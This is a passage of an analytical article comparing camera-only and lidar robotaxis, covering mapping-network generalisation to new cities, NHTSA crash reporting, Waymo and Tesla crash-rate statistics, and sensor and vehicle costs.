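The ranking of camera and lidar also differs between studies. In *SAM-guided Pseudo Label Enhancement for Multi-modal 3D Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Lu and Kim, 2025), which tests the same move, also without any adaptation, the camera network scores slightly higher than the lidar network, at 47.3 against 45.5. Using both sensors scores 49.1. The combination is best in each study, but by only 1.8 points in the later one.

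A car without an HD map has to find the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it, much as some networks do when they draw road maps from live sensor data. For years these networks appeared to do this well, partly because many of the test streets were also in the training data. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) separated the training and test streets, one network's mean average precision fell from 48.8 to 19.0. Newer models still have this problem. When mapping an area of 100 by 50 metres, *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which combines cameras with aerial photographs, scores 90.1 on streets that overlap its training areas and 39.3 on streets outside them.

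These networks had largely memorised the streets, and Tesla's performance in Austin may also depend on memorisation. Memorisation can also help in new cities if a company's customers drive everywhere, because their video could give the network a rough memory of those cities. But a network small enough to run in a car can store only limited detail about each junction.

Adding lidar changes what a mapping network finds on unfamiliar streets. The scores below are for an area of 60 by 30 metres, in parts of Boston and Singapore that the models had not trained on. The first row comes from *Unveiling the Hidden* (2024) and the rest from *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

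| Model | Sensors | Crossings | Lane dividers | Road edges | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | Cameras | 37.2 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| MapTRv2 | Cameras and lidar | 18.8 | 29.5 | 61.7 | 36.6 |
| MapTracker | Cameras | 45.9 | 30.0 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| DAMap | Cameras and lidar | 19.2 | 32.8 | 66.1 | 39.4 |
| ReSMap | Cameras and satellite images | 69.5 | 36.6 | 58.7 | 54.9 |

The two versions of MapTRv2 have the same mean, but the one with lidar is much better at road edges, which often have a raised kerb, and much worse at crossings, which are flat paint. Lidar may not be the only cause, since the version with lidar was trained for 110 passes through its data and the other for 24, and longer training gives a network more chance to memorise. MapTracker's mean is slightly better than DAMap's, but unlike DAMap, it also uses earlier frames. With the three front cameras switched off, MapTracker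 drops to 10.8 and DAMap only to 34.2.

The best result uses satellite images rather than lidar or more driving. These images are available for almost every city before a robotaxi service starts there, and a camera-only company could use them without adding hardware to its cars. However, they could not show recent road works or how far away a pedestrian is.

### Lidar models shift too

Lidar networks also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. Rist, Triess and colleagues (*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, 2026) trained networks to label lidar points in one dataset and tested them on others. A network trained on Waymo's public data scored 74.7 on that data but 43.4 on nuScenes, where a network trained on nuScenes scored 69.7. A network trained on KITTI, a German dataset, scored 61.1 on KITTI but about 36 on each of the other two.

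Wider data helped here as well. Adding KITTI to the Waymo training data raised the nuScenes score from 43.4 to 52.7. The researchers also raised the score to 50.2 with Waymo data alone, by training the network to predict which parts of the space around the car were empty, using many sweeps combined. They conclude that simply pooling datasets doesn't solve the problem.

These drops come from tests that changed the lidar as well as the place. KITTI used one 64-beam lidar, nuScenes used one 32-beam lidar, and Waymo used several of its own design. *AutoExpert* (2025) also attributes the poor results of a detector trained on Argoverse 2 and run on nuScenes to differences between lidars. A robotaxi company that fits the same lidar in every city avoids this part of the problem except when it changes its hardware. Waymo's sixth-generation suite has four lidars instead of five, so its engineers can't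 assume that models trained on data from the Jaguars will work equally well on the Ojai.

The position of the lidar matters too. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-view Domain Generalization via Geometric Consistency for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, study the extreme case of moving a model between cars, drones and aircraft. A lidar on a car mostly records the fronts of buildings, while one on an aircraft mostly records roofs. Mounting the sensor half a metre higher on a taller taxi is a much smaller change of the same kind.

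Some lidar skills transfer much better. *UniFlow* (2025) covers networks that estimate how each point is moving without identifying the object it belongs to. Training on several datasets together improved these networks even on lidars that were not in the training data, and the range of speeds in the data mattered more than the density of the points. Delivery vans look different from city to city, but the physics of their movement is the same. A car that only needs to avoid a moving cluster of points may therefore lose less performance in a new place than these labelling scores suggest.

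*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) took a lidar detector trained on German streets and tested it on four other datasets, mostly American. In one comparison, the detector scored 55.3 on Waymo's data, while one trained on that data scored 67.9. The researchers traced most of the difficulty to the size of cars, which are larger in the United States, and a simple correction for average size recovered much of the loss.

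A camera model can make the same mistake with worse consequences. Suppose a model has learned from American roads that vehicles are typically 1.9 metres tall, and it meets a European car that is 1.5 metres tall and 100 metres away. If it judged distance from apparent height alone, it would put the car at 127 metres. A lidar detector trained on the same roads might draw a box a metre too long, but it would still put the near end of the car at 100 metres. In practice, a camera model also uses other clues, and Tesla's plans for Europe could include European training data.

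### What long supervised drives can prove

Wayve, a London company whose driving software learns mainly from camera video, reported in 2025 on supervised trials in 500 cities. Wang and colleagues, whose lead researcher is funded by a Waymo grant, take Wayve's work as evidence that a large model can drive without retraining in cities that resemble those in its training data, but still needs examples of human driving from places where traffic behaves very differently. Some Tesla owners have also posted drives of thousands of miles on supervised FSD without taking over.

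Such drives show breadth, since a model that had only memorised a few cities would soon get into trouble on a trip across the country. They are much weaker evidence of safety without a driver. One 3,000-mile drive with no takeover shows with 95% confidence only that the car needs help less than once in 1,000 miles, a figure found by dividing the miles driven by three. Human drivers go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes serious enough for the police to record.

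People also choose which drives to post. If a car needed help once every 1,000 miles on average, the chance of completing 3,000 miles without help would be e⁻³, or about 5%. If 100 owners tried it, about five would succeed, and most people would hear mainly about those drives.

Companies could still use supervised driving to answer the narrower question of how much worse a system drives in a new place, because takeovers are far more common than crashes. Suppose drivers take over once every 50 miles in cities that are well represented in the training data, or 400 times in 20,000 miles. If the system were 20% worse in poorly represented cities, drivers there would take over 480 times in the same distance. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 30, so a difference of 80 would stand out. The roads would have to be similar, and drivers in both groups would have to be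 equally quick to take over. Tesla and Wayve both have enough miles for this comparison, and finding no clear difference would be strong evidence for the fleet-data argument, though only for mistakes that a supervising driver notices.

### How lidar companies borrow camera footage

Companies that use lidar could also get broad training data. In *Sensor2Sensor*, a paper mostly from Waymo, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the data self-driving fleets collect covers a limited range of places and rare events. Dashcam and internet videos cover far more places. They also contain a high proportion of unusual events, since few people save or share a video of an ordinary drive. But Waymo can't train its cars on these videos directly, because a dashcam has one camera and no lidar.

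Sensor2Sensor converts a dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors might have recorded. No large collection of dashcam videos with matching sensor logs existed to train it on, so the researchers generated the videos from the logs. They took about 100,000 ten-second scenes from self-driving cars' logs, built a moving 3D reconstruction of each, and rendered it as a dashcam would have filmed it, with a cheap wide-angle lens and a slightly crooked mounting. A generative model trained on these pairs learned to produce eight camera views and a lidar point cloud from a single dashcam video.

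The researchers then applied the model to real footage, including crashes and near-collisions at night. They asked 26 people to rank its results against those of two alternative methods for realism and agreement with the original video. On dashcam footage, the raters put Sensor2Sensor first for 83% of the images and 68% of the point clouds. By a standard measure of distance between point clouds, its generated lidar was also 13% closer to real lidar than that of X-Drive, an existing method. The paper doesn't measure how much a driving system improves after training on the converted videos.

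The converted lidar is limited more basically by the dashcam, which records only what is in front of it. The model has to invent most of what lies beside and behind the car, and it has to infer every distance from the picture, as a camera-only car does. If it places a stopped lorry at 90 metres when the lorry was at 50, the new log will contain a neat cluster of lidar points at 90 metres. This error hardly matters for testing how a car's planner responds to a lorry stopped across the road, because the event is still plausible, but it matters a great deal for teaching a perception network how far away unusual objects are. For that, a lidar company still has to send a lidar-equipped car to places where unusual objects turn up.

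## What the crash records show in old and new cities

Tests on research models suggest how much accuracy a network loses in an unfamiliar city, but not how often a robotaxi crashes there. Crash records could show this if they included crash rates for both Waymo and Tesla, in cities each company knows and in newer ones. If critics of camera-only cars are right, Tesla's rate should rise more than Waymo's in newer cities. Waymo publishes enough data to estimate both of its rates, but Tesla doesn't publish either of its own.

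### What companies have to report

The crash counts come from reports filed under the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Robotaxi companies must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A crash therefore counts even if the system handed over control just before the impact. It also counts if the robotaxi touched nothing but its driving contributed to a collision between others.

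Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues found one report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then raised the threshold. Companies now have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. They report other crashes monthly if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. Smaller damage also counts if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

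That last rule changes the mix of reported crashes. A company no longer has to report a crash in which a human driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and does $600 of damage, but it must still report one in which the robotaxi does the same damage to someone else's car. Counts since June 2025 should therefore contain fewer minor crashes and a larger share in which the robotaxi was the striking vehicle. Tesla's first robotaxi crash reports date from July 2025, so the new threshold covers all of them. Waymo's reports include crashes from before and after the change.

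The amended order also doesn't require a report if someone complains of a minor injury but doesn't go to hospital, the damage is under $1,000 and the other vehicle hit the self-driving one. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, which was more accurate under the old rules. If Waymo has stopped reporting these exempt crashes, its recent injury rate will look slightly too low.

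The biggest omission from the crash records is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that the counts are not adjusted for fleet size or miles driven, because companies don't have to disclose either. Waymo discloses its driverless miles voluntarily.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep a crash description confidential. According to Torque News, Tesla did so for all of its first 18 reports, while Waymo's 697 reports included detailed accounts of what each vehicle did. Tesla's descriptions became public in May 2026.

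### How to set a human benchmark

A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and it usually starts from police reports. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so 68 injury crashes in police files represent about 100 actual ones. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate in its human benchmark by 47%.

The choice of streets matters more than this correction. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average rate is 3.2. A robotaxi that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with 6.2, the human rate for that mix of streets. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, based on where its cars drive. The method is sound, but it depends on good local data and cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

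A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the right human benchmark is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the rate of crashes instead would make a robotaxi fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look 1.8 times as bad.

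### Waymo's five cities

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets through June 2026. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human benchmark | Waymo's reduction | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.01 and 0.10 |
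| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.02 and 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 and 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 and 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 and 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.01 and 0.21 |

The five mileages add up to 271.3 million, so the table leaves out the cities where Waymo opened service in 2026, such as Orlando, Dallas and Nashville. Austin and Atlanta are the newest cities with published rates.

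Waymo has done well in both old and new cities. Its rates work out to about 18 injury crashes over 29.7 million miles in Austin and Atlanta combined (0.61 per million miles), and about 165 over 241.6 million miles in the three older cities (0.68 per million). Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also slightly rarer in the two newer cities, at 0.24 and 0.23 per million miles, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 in the older ones.

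But with only eighteen crashes, the true injury rate in the newer cities could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% lower to 45% higher than in the older ones. Waymo's crash rate is therefore very unlikely to double when it moves to a new city, but an increase of a third is possible.

Averages over a city's whole history could also hide a bad start. Austin's 21 million miles, for example, combine its first weeks with everything since. The newer cities have had only recent software, while the Phoenix figures go back to 2020, so better software could have offset any increase in crashes from moving to a new city without that appearing in the table. Waymo links to earlier versions of its data, so a researcher could subtract one release from the next and follow each city from its first quarter.

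Percentage reductions would be a misleading way to compare Waymo's safety between cities. Waymo has 87% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark in Atlanta and 71% fewer in Phoenix, yet its cars have more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Phoenix. The reduction is larger in Atlanta because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high.

The main result holds without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes. Removing the correction would lower the benchmark for all five cities from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The reduction also varies sensibly with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 15 crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with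 169 expected, and a car has little control over being hit from behind.

Crash rates miss failures that don't cause collisions. Waymos have passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeways, but these incidents caused no reported collisions, so they don't affect the table. Several of the problems that a new place is most likely to cause could happen for months without raising the crash rate.

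### How many miles a comparison needs

A record of zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when human drivers would be expected to have more crashes over the same miles. If human drivers have r crashes per million miles, the chance that they would have none in m million miles is e^(−r·m). By the same divide-by-three rule that applies to test drives, a fleet needs 3/r million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is lower than theirs.

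Austin's benchmark for human drivers is 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a robotaxi service would need to drive about 18 million miles without one to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven 21 million miles there without one, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 3.6. If Waymo's crash rate matched the human benchmark, the chance of it having none would be under 3%, so it narrowly passes the test. A stricter version, which also allows for the possibility that Waymo is worse than human drivers, would need 21.7 million miles, slightly more than Waymo has driven.

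Atlanta doesn't pass either test. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, and there is about a 15% chance they would have none. Waymo needs nearly 14 million miles there before a record with no such crashes would be strong evidence that it is safer than human drivers. In Los Angeles, a count of zero is conclusive because human drivers would be expected to have 10.

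Comparing death rates takes even more miles. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving, or 0.022 per million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

### The IIHS study and the Austin result

Teoh and colleagues carried out their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Two of them had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies, and the team relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, but it made its own judgements about the crashes.

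They removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, whereas Waymo's method raises the human crash count to allow for unreported crashes. They started with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged multiple reports of the same incident, which left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 because the incident was not on a public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a human was driving, and two more because the description was missing. For the remaining 736, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver in it.

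| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

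Waymo's overall crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% range from 0.25 to 0.40. The researchers' judgements of which crashes were reportable are subjective because they rely on written descriptions, but they are consistent with the SGO records, which list police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and only 16% of the others. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Waymo's own researchers, also found a reduction, of 55%, over the first 7.1 million driverless miles.

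Austin appears to be an exception, but Waymo's record there is too small to be good evidence that even multi-sensor cars do badly in a new city. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55% higher. The 95% range for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo could be much safer than human drivers in Austin or much less safe.

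Waymo's later figure for Austin, 84% fewer injury crashes, doesn't contradict this. It covers 38 times as many miles and counts only injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted all crashes serious enough for a police report, and nobody was hurt in either of the two Austin crashes.

The two human benchmarks also differ, most of all in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo estimates 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS benchmark averages over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is about 90% below its own benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS one. The 47% figure is too low, because the 0.67 includes minor complaints that police files would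 often miss.

Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures allow a rough test of whether Waymo's cars crashed more often in their first miles in each city. The cars drove under half a million driverless miles a year in Phoenix in 2021 and 2022, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and slightly more than that in Austin in 2024. They had 3 crashes in those 1.5 million miles, or 1.9 per million. At the later years' rate of 1.26 per million, they would have had about two. The risk may have been higher in the early miles, but one extra crash is no evidence of it.

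Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate because fewer people are there to be hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag figure shows the same 82% reduction. That answers the objection well for the overall comparison with humans.

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future cities or to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates without mileage data. The study's data end six months before Tesla's service began.

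### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the NHTSA data from July 2025 to September 2026. A safety monitor was in the car in 19 of them, and the other 24 happened over nearly 2 million driverless miles. Motorhead dates the first driverless crash to May 2026, but a crash record that Tesla updated in March, copied by Platform Aeronaut, already lists no driver or operator, so the number of driverless crashes may be slightly different.

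Most of the early crashes were minor. EVWire, which interprets the record in Tesla's favour, reports that the Austin fleet had 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 miles an hour. In several, human drivers ran into the back of a stopped Tesla. In one, described in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in 14 Crashes in Eight Months*, a city bus hit a parked robotaxi. Waymo leaves legally parked cars out of its comparison with human drivers because police data don't count them as vehicles in a crash. A fair comparison would leave out Tesla's too.

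Two of the crashes with a monitor caused injuries, in July and October 2025, and one of them led to hospital treatment, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla first filed a crash as property damage only and later changed the entry, so early injury counts can be too low.

Motorhead lists one driverless crash with an injury, which required hospital treatment. This may be the September 2026 Dallas crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car hit a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour that also led to a hospital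 visit. It is unclear whether that car had a supervisor, so the total number of driverless injury crashes is one or two.

In July, Tesla's AI chief said that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Motorhead's count, driverless Teslas were crashing about three times a month at the time, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. Even an injury-free record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety, because human drivers with the IIHS injury rate for Austin, 1.42 per million miles, would drive 380,000 miles without an injury crash 58% of the time.

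Published mileage suggests that Tesla's driverless crash rate has fallen, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles, citing nine driverless crashes in August and six in September. TechRadar put the driverless total at one million miles in early September, so the first million miles had about 18 crashes and the second about six. If the crash rate had stayed constant, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the mileage figures come from different sources and late reports could add to September's count. Tesla was expanding during this period and opened in Miami in early July. The trend gives no sign that new cities made its cars less safe, though better software could have hidden a modest decline.

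The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced on 2 December can't be used in these calculations. Kothari notes that the figure may include supervised rides and earlier testing. It probably does, because without them each of 1,300 cars would have had to drive about 98 miles a day after September, and the fleet was still growing. Dividing the 24 crashes by 10 million miles would also compare crashes up to September with miles up to December, and would make Tesla look about five times safer than the matching figures do.

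### Comparing like with like

The fairest available comparison of the two fleets uses all crashes reported to NHTSA, since both companies must file these reports. Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads.

| | Waymo, July 2021 to December 2024 | Tesla, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50.0 million | Nearly 2 million |
| Reported driverless crashes | 372 | 24 |
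| Crashes per million miles | 7.4 | About 12 |
| 95% range for that rate | 6.7 to 8.2 | 8 to 18 |

Tesla's rate looks about 60% higher than Waymo's, but the two rates weren't calculated the same way. Teoh and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of all incidents, such as those in car parks and those that weren't really crashes. Removing a quarter of Tesla's would leave 18, or 9 per million miles, with a range of about 5 to 14 that includes Waymo's rate. But Waymo reported its crashes under the old threshold. Robotaxis were standing still in 58% of the crashes in the study, and companies would not have to report many of those bumps under the new rules, so applying these rules to Waymo would lower its rate and widen the gap. Tesla's cars probably do have more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's did, but the records don't show how many more.

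Three of Tesla's driverless-era crashes happened while a remote human was driving. Excluding them lowers Tesla's crash rate by about an eighth, but a passenger would have little reason to exclude them.

Injury crashes are a better measure of harm, but there are too few to show which company is safer. One injury crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. With only one crash, the true rate could be as low as 0.01 or as high as 2.8, about four times Waymo's.

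Whether Tesla appears safer than human drivers depends on the benchmark. At Waymo's figure for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 6.5 in 2 million miles. The chance of their having one or none is about 1%, which would be good evidence for Tesla. At the IIHS figure of 1.42, they would be expected to have 2.8, and the chance rises to 22%. Waymo's benchmark describes the streets that Waymo drives on. Tesla's first Houston area was in the suburbs, where human drivers crash less, so the lower benchmark may be more appropriate for part of its fleet.

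The same problem affects claims that Tesla is much worse than human drivers. In February, when the fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles, Fortune calculated that humans were four times safer by Tesla's own metrics. But most reported robotaxi crashes are too minor for a human driver to report. Humans in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Tesla's driverless cars would match them if 29% of their 24 crashes were serious enough for a police report. In the IIHS study, 22% of all companies' crashes were that serious, but under a looser threshold that included more trivial crashes. Applying the IIHS method to Tesla's crash descriptions, which are now public, could settle the question.

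### What the comparison can't isolate

Even an exact difference between the two crash rates would not show how much lidar affects safety, because the fleets differ in much more than their sensors.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Driverless experience | Public rides since 2020 | Since January 2026 |
| HD maps | In every city | None |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Advise it, and sometimes drive it at under 10 miles an hour |
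| Roads | City streets, with freeways since 2025 except during suspensions | No higher-speed routes without a supervisor in the car as of July 2026 |
| First service areas | Opened after months of mapping and testing | Some very small, as in Houston |

Some of these differences favour Tesla. Driving at low speeds in a small suburban area should produce few serious crashes, whatever sensors the car uses. Others favour Waymo, which has had years to find and fix its mistakes. Ideally, a comparison would use each company's first 2 million driverless miles, but Waymo drove most of its first 2 million in Phoenix, with software that is now several generations old.

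Cruise's cars had lidar and radar, as Waymo's did, but the two fleets had different crash records. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. In driverless crashes that serious, the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor 22% of the time, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise never released the mileage needed to turn these figures into crash rates, and the fleets drove in different places. Whatever caused the gap, it wasn't the presence or absence of lidar, since both fleets had it.

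A better design would compare the change in Tesla's crash rate from Austin to its newer cities with the change in Waymo's from its older cities to its newer ones. This would largely cancel differences between the companies that stay the same everywhere, such as how willingly each reports small crashes and how good its cars are in general. Differences that change with the city would remain. Waymo starts service in a new city with a map and months of supervised testing, so a larger increase in Tesla's crash rate could still come from less preparation rather than the lack of lidar.

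Waymo had 0.68 injury crashes per million miles in its older cities and 0.61 in its newer ones, which shows no loss of safety. The same comparison for Tesla requires its miles by city, because a city with four crashes may have had four times the driving of a city with one. Tesla's crash locations are already partly public. All 17 incidents up to March 2026 were in Austin. Later ones include the Houston crash with the tree stump and the Dallas pothole. Loynds reports that all four driverless Cybercab crashes were in Austin, and that supervised ones occurred in Austin, Lehi in Utah, Philadelphia and Tampa.

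The miles needed would not be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate r₁ to rate r₂ with 95% confidence, a company needs about

7.84 · (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

million miles in each group of cities. If Tesla had 12 reported crashes per million miles in Austin and 18 in newer cities, it would need about 6.5 million miles in each group. For injury crashes, a rise from 0.67 to 1 per million miles would take about 120 million in each, which even Waymo doesn't have in its newer cities. At its current pace, Tesla could reach the smaller number within months, and its own logs already contain the miles by city.

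## What sensors, computing and each new city cost

A company that can afford more cars collects crash records and training data sooner, and Tesla based much of its case for cameras on this. Cheap cars would drive more miles, which would improve the software, and better software would sell more cars. Miller calls this a virtuous cycle. In 2019, using only cameras saved perhaps $100,000 a car. The gap has since shrunk, and sensors now make up a small part of the cost of running a robotaxi.

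### What a lidar costs

Carnegie Mellon's winning car in 2007 carried more than $250,000 worth of sensors, according to Miller. A single lidar still cost about $75,000 in the early 2010s, when Musk first called the technology too expensive, according to Contrary Research. Dividing a lidar maker's product revenue by its unit sales gives a rough average price for today.

| Maker and period | Lidars sold | Product revenue | Average per lidar |
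|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai, 2024 | 501,889 | RMB 1,966 million | RMB 3,918 ($577) |
| Hesai, 2025 | 1,620,406 | RMB 2,983 million | RMB 1,841 ($271) |
| Hesai, April to June 2026 | 628,275 | RMB 860 million | RMB 1,368 ($202) |
| RoboSense, first half of 2025 | 266,800 | RMB 721 million | RMB 2,702 ($398) |
| RoboSense, first half of 2026 | 719,200 | RMB 958 million | RMB 1,332 ($196) |

Both makers are Chinese, and all dollar figures use the June 2026 exchange rate. The yearly numbers come from Hesai (2026), and the latest quarter's come from Hesai's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The other two rows come from RoboSense's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

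A robotaxi's lidar costs more than these averages suggest. EVMagz reports that short-range blind-spot sensors and lidars for robotic lawnmowers made up about half of RoboSense's shipments in one recent quarter, which pulled the average down. Waymo designs its own lidars, which have a longer range than most carmakers need. It attributes part of its savings to the wider market but gives no price.

The cheap units matter because a company can now put lidar on the cars it sells and collect data from them. In 2019, adding lidar would have made those cars cost more than customers would pay. According to Hesai's latest results, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto now offers up to four Hesai lidars on its L6, a family car that sells for around RMB 250,000 ($37,000). Four lidars at the average price cost about $800.

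### From sensors to whole cars

Estimates for sensor suites vary widely, partly because some include the computer. Contrary Research cites a 2024 report that put Tesla's sensors at $400 a car and those on Waymo's fifth-generation Jaguars at $12,700. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* gives an expected cost of less than $20,000 for all of Waymo's sixth-generation driving hardware, under half the price of the fifth. Gary Black Tracker (2026), an investment account, estimates $10,000 for the sixth-generation sensors and $14,000 for the computer. A reasonable round estimate of the extra cost of a multi-sensor suite is therefore $10,000 a car.

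The prices of complete cars differ by much more than that.

| Car | Lidars | Cost per car | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Cybercab | 0 | $30,000 | Tesla's target |
| Baidu RT6 | 8 | Under $30,000 | Baidu's price |
| Pony.ai robotaxi for 2027 | Number not given | Under $33,000 | Pony.ai's target |
| Waymo Ojai | 4 | $75,000 or $125,000 | Investors' estimates |
| Waymo Jaguar I-PACE | 5 | About $200,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate |

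The RT6 price comes from ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Its lidar count comes from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' description of the car at its 2022 launch, so later versions may differ. Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, announced its target in *Pony.ai at Auto China 2026* (2026). If both Chinese figures are right, a car with lidar can cost about as much as Tesla hopes to pay for one without it.

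Waymo can't simply match those prices, because Chinese companies build their cars where parts and labour are cheaper. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, which relays Morgan Stanley's estimates, puts the Ojai's base vehicle at about $38,000 and its driving hardware at under $20,000. American tariffs on the Chinese-built body would add $10,000 to $20,000. These costs total at most $78,000, and the article doesn't explain the other $47,000 or so of the $125,000 estimate. The lower estimate, from Gary Black Tracker, is $75,000, including $10,000 for fitting and shipping.

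### The cost per mile

A robotaxi drives many more miles than a private car, so the same sensors cost less per mile. An extra $10,000 of sensors adds 3.3 cents a mile over 300,000 miles, or 6.7 cents if they wear out after 150,000. The longer distance is plausible, since *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet* gives a design life of 600,000 kilometres (373,000 miles) for Pony.ai's current car.

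A company that borrowed the $10,000 at 10% a year and repaid it evenly over five years would pay about $2,500 in interest, bringing the total to 4.2 cents a mile. Robotaxis also drive without passengers, and *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes a study that found Waymo's cars in California drove 1.71 miles for every mile with a rider. At that ratio, the sensors cost about 7 cents per paid mile. In February, Electrek put Tesla's rides at $1.99 a kilometre, or about $3.20 a mile, so the extra sensors would take about 2% of Tesla's fare and a smaller share of Waymo's higher fare.

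The rest of the car adds more to the cost difference than the sensors do. If an Ojai really costs $125,000 and a Cybercab $30,000, the Ojai costs 32 cents more per mile, and only a tenth of that comes from the sensors.

### The computer in the car

Companies pay for computing in the car, in the data centres that train the software, and in the simulators that test it. Only the car's computer limits how large the driving model can be, because it has to run the whole model many times a second.

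| Computer | Status | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 3 | In cars built from 2019 to early 2023 | One-eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth |
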